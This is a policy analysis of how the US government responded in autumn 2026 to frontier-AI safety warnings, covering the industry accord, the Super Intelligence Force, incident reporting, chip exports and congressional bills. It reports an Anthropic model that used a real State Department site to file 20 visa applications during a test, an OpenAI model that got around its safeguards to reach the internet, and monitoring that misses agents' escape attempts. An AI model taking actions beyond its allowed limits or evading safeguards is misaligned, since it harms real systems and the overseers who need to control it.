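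Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The signatories also did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Suppose an auditor found that a company's monitoring missed a third of its agents' attempts to leave the test environment. The board committee would be expected to get the fault repaired, but the accord would give the government no way to stop the company from training the model in the meantime.

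The signatories did not rule out stricter measures. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes their statement that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, treated the accord as sufficient and announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

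Trump seemed closer to Sacks's view. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and, on the same day, vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to matter more than the Industrial Revolution. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), published by the Czech news site iDNES.cz, he does not fear that AI could escape human control, and he argues that nobody can slow its development. He had therefore accepted the outside evaluators, which were part of Amodei's first step, but not Amodei's reason for slowing down.

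### What the Super Intelligence Force has done

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other members of its leadership are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump told them to ensure "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (Gulf News, *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*) and to talk to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

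Clayton, a former prosecutor and financial regulator, had run the intelligence agencies for only two months. When the Wall Street Journal asked him about AI, he said that "the risk of not being first is high". STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) takes the quote from Reuters. The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government should do about them. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027.

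The Force's first problem came from Anthropic. During tests in May and August, one of the company's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

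The Force then said that AI developers must disclose such incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, attribute the demand to Anthropic's reports of incidents involving government systems. A few days later, at the Force's first formal meeting, Michael got the job of designing the reporting process. Anthropic may therefore have to report its failures through a system designed by the official who calls the company a supply-chain risk. It will have less reason to be frank if it expects him to use its reports against it.

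The visa applications are the clearest evidence from that autumn that an incident prompted officials to act. Officials made a specific demand within days of learning about a specific failure, which involved one of their own websites. But LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold and other advocates had already called for mandatory incident reports. The incident probably determined when the Force acted, but the idea may have come from the advocates. Nobody has published the drafts or minutes that would settle this.

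On 12 November the Force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report attacks by AI without fear of legal consequences. Michael described progress on national standards for reports by AI developers. Leicht had expected officials to respond to an AI attack by buying better firewalls, and the November agenda was fairly close to that. If a bank reports an attack quickly, other banks can protect themselves, but officials cannot learn from the report whether a company should have built the attacking agent.

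At a later meeting the companies set dates for the promises they had made in September. iDNES.cz reports that they agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and that the independent committee that will judge whether they keep to the accord should meet by 31 January 2027. The Force has so far followed up the accord without adding a penalty for breaking it.

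The Justice Department created its own task force to work with Clayton's. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it is meant to protect America's lead from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI. It will also advise on laws that encourage innovation "without burdensome regulation". Its stated aims do not include preventing a law-abiding American company from losing control of its own system.

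Trump has also tried to change how people feel about AI. After the midterm elections, he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) describes the new name as part of an effort to repair AI's poor public reputation. Trump would probably have other priorities if he thought AI might soon escape control.

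### A hotline and a trade in chips

During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue, with the next exchange due by November.

A hotline could help a lot in a crisis. If escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and a call from Washington could prevent retaliation. But the hotline does not limit what either country builds. Katzke and Futerman wanted governments to verify that neither side was building superintelligence, and neither government has announced anything like that.

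The two countries also trade in AI chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, although a government convinced of the strategic value of superintelligence ought to keep its best chips from its main rival. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Clayton may fear coming second, but the government as a whole has not behaved as though winning a race mattered above all else, and it evidently cared about Nvidia's sales too.

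Congress may now tighten export rules because of a scandal at Nvidia that has little to do with warnings about AI. In November the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his ties to a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied for it. Angry members of both parties pushed to add export restrictions to the annual defence bill. Amodei endorsed three export bills the same month. If they pass, the scandal will probably have helped more than his essay, though he will be able to say that Congress did what he asked.

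### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, several AI companies called for limits within hours of each other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He now wants Congress to pass a law, because voluntary promises cannot protect the public from a company that ignores them.

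Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes Amodei's proposed law, which would apply only to the companies with the most advanced models. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new model or use it internally, as well as before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release. Outside evaluators would work inside every company. For 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a model much more capable than earlier ones to help build its successors, except in safety research. Regulators could also stop companies from passing certain levels of capability until safety improved to match, but Amodei does not propose specific levels.

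Anthropic has started to do a little of this on its own. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it for research that makes later models more capable, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* explains. Amodei calls these measures experiments and does not promise to keep them.

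He is asking Congress to impose a wait at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has chosen. The difference makes sense when companies are racing. A company eight weeks ahead of its nearest rival might lose a quarter of its lead by waiting 14 days, and all of it by waiting 60. It could keep its lead through the longer wait only if its rival had to wait too. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

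OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued that even if an AI were perfectly aligned, meaning that it had exactly the goals its makers intended, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Amodei, by contrast, thinks careful companies can make the risks very small. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Officials would need a way to measure how far a machine surpasses people, which is difficult because a model that can prove theorems may be worse than a clerk at filling in a form.

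VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, also report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. They add that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. The companies' leaders asked for less, so an official who granted all their requests would still leave some of their employees dissatisfied.

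Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", in which large companies obtain rules that they can afford and smaller competitors cannot. He argued that the costs would be the same for companies of any size, and that the plan would not work for the many small models that businesses customise for themselves. Amodei replies that his rules would spare smaller companies. This answers most of the objection, but a start-up that caught up with Anthropic would face the full cost just when it became a serious competitor. Sparing small companies also creates a gap, because anyone who downloads a smaller model may be able to remove its safeguards.

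In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will push its rivals to copy them. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster, and that its own practices are still far from good enough. He thinks Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful management can make AI safe.

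### Congress after the midterm elections

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Many may have been thinking of their electricity bills or their jobs rather than extinction, and Lau and colleagues describe a Democratic agenda that includes data centres, surveillance and the Nvidia scandal as well as companies' disclosure of safety incidents.

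The new majority has not agreed on how to organise its work on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, did not rule out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee heads lobbied against it because they wanted to keep the subject in their own committees. More than two dozen members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which will investigate AI failures and help write bills. One of its three leaders is Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who worried in 2025 that China might be the first to automate AI research. He is still concerned about American leadership, which is one of the caucus's aims, and now also works on safety.

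Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and her new version may be the bill closest to Amodei's proposals. It would require more reports of safety incidents, and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. States could still pass stricter laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

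On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency". The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* reports that he conceded AI might turn out well without new laws, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry". A senator can accept that argument without believing that AGI is near. Sanders also cited polls in which 70 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their communities and 81 percent thought Congress was doing too little to regulate AI. He and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid superintelligence, whereas Amodei wants companies to approach it slowly.

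Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, two thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override him. With every member voting, that takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. A bill on incident reports, which the Force already wants, might get that many votes or even Trump's signature, but a ban on superintelligence almost certainly would get neither.

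States may act before the federal government does. On 18 November California recommended safety laws, including continuing oversight of developers and powers for emergencies, to fill what it called a federal "gap" (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

### Which predictions held up

The table compares what Amodei asked for in his two essays with what the federal government had done by early December.

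| Request | Federal response |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators in every company | A voluntary promise to use an outside auditor or evaluator |
| Compulsory risk assessments and tests | No law |
| Reports of serious incidents | A demand for immediate disclosure, with the process still in preparation |
| Power to block training or release | No new law |
| A wait before a model helps build its successor | No law |
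| Coordination with China | A hotline and a dialogue |
| Tighter limits on chip exports | One interim rule on renting chips abroad, with bills under negotiation |

The response to requests that would slow companies down is so far best described as delay. Eleven weeks passed between Amodei's first essay and his second without a new federal law. This supports the advocates who want to start early because governments take years to act. But eleven weeks is a short time for Congress, which spent most of it campaigning or waiting for its new members.

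There has been some caution, mainly about detecting and reporting failures. The companies did more to slow development than the government did. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its top models after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI's managers had the evidence in their own logs and could act the same day.

Trump made American leadership in AI his policy in July 2025, long before these warnings, so the events of autumn 2026 are weak evidence of how such warnings would affect a government that was not already trying to lead. Those who feared that warnings would start a race can point to Clayton's remark and the Force's instructions, but Trump has not announced a state project to build AGI.

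The predictions of state control were somewhat more accurate. By October, two months after Leicht forecast a security takeover, an intelligence chief led the Force, with a Pentagon official as his deputy. Herd had also expected security officials to be among the first to take an interest. But two of the Force's four leaders come from civilian agencies, and the Force has not tried to run a company. It has less direct power over Anthropic than the officials who signed the June export order had.

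People in government responded very differently to much the same warnings. Sacks saw them as a commercial trick. Clayton talked about coming second. Sanders, who in June had wanted the public to own half of the AI industry, called for emergency action in December, and Burnham proposed a global pact although the British government had rejected a ban on superintelligence. Most of them stayed close to their earlier positions. Perhaps people take from a warning whatever suits their existing views, or perhaps the warnings came too recently to change anyone's mind. Moran's position changed more than the others', but he had heard testimony in Congress about the dangers of AGI more than a year earlier.

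Separating the effect of the warnings from that of other events is even harder. Between July and early December officials learned about the breakouts, heard from the companies, read the polls, fought an election and followed a spy scandal. They were also reacting to each other. Some responses have a fairly clear trigger, such as the demand for incident reports after the visa applications. The accord followed the breakouts by two months and Amodei's essay by 17 days, and it gave the companies a way to reassure the public without new rules, which they may have wanted anyway.
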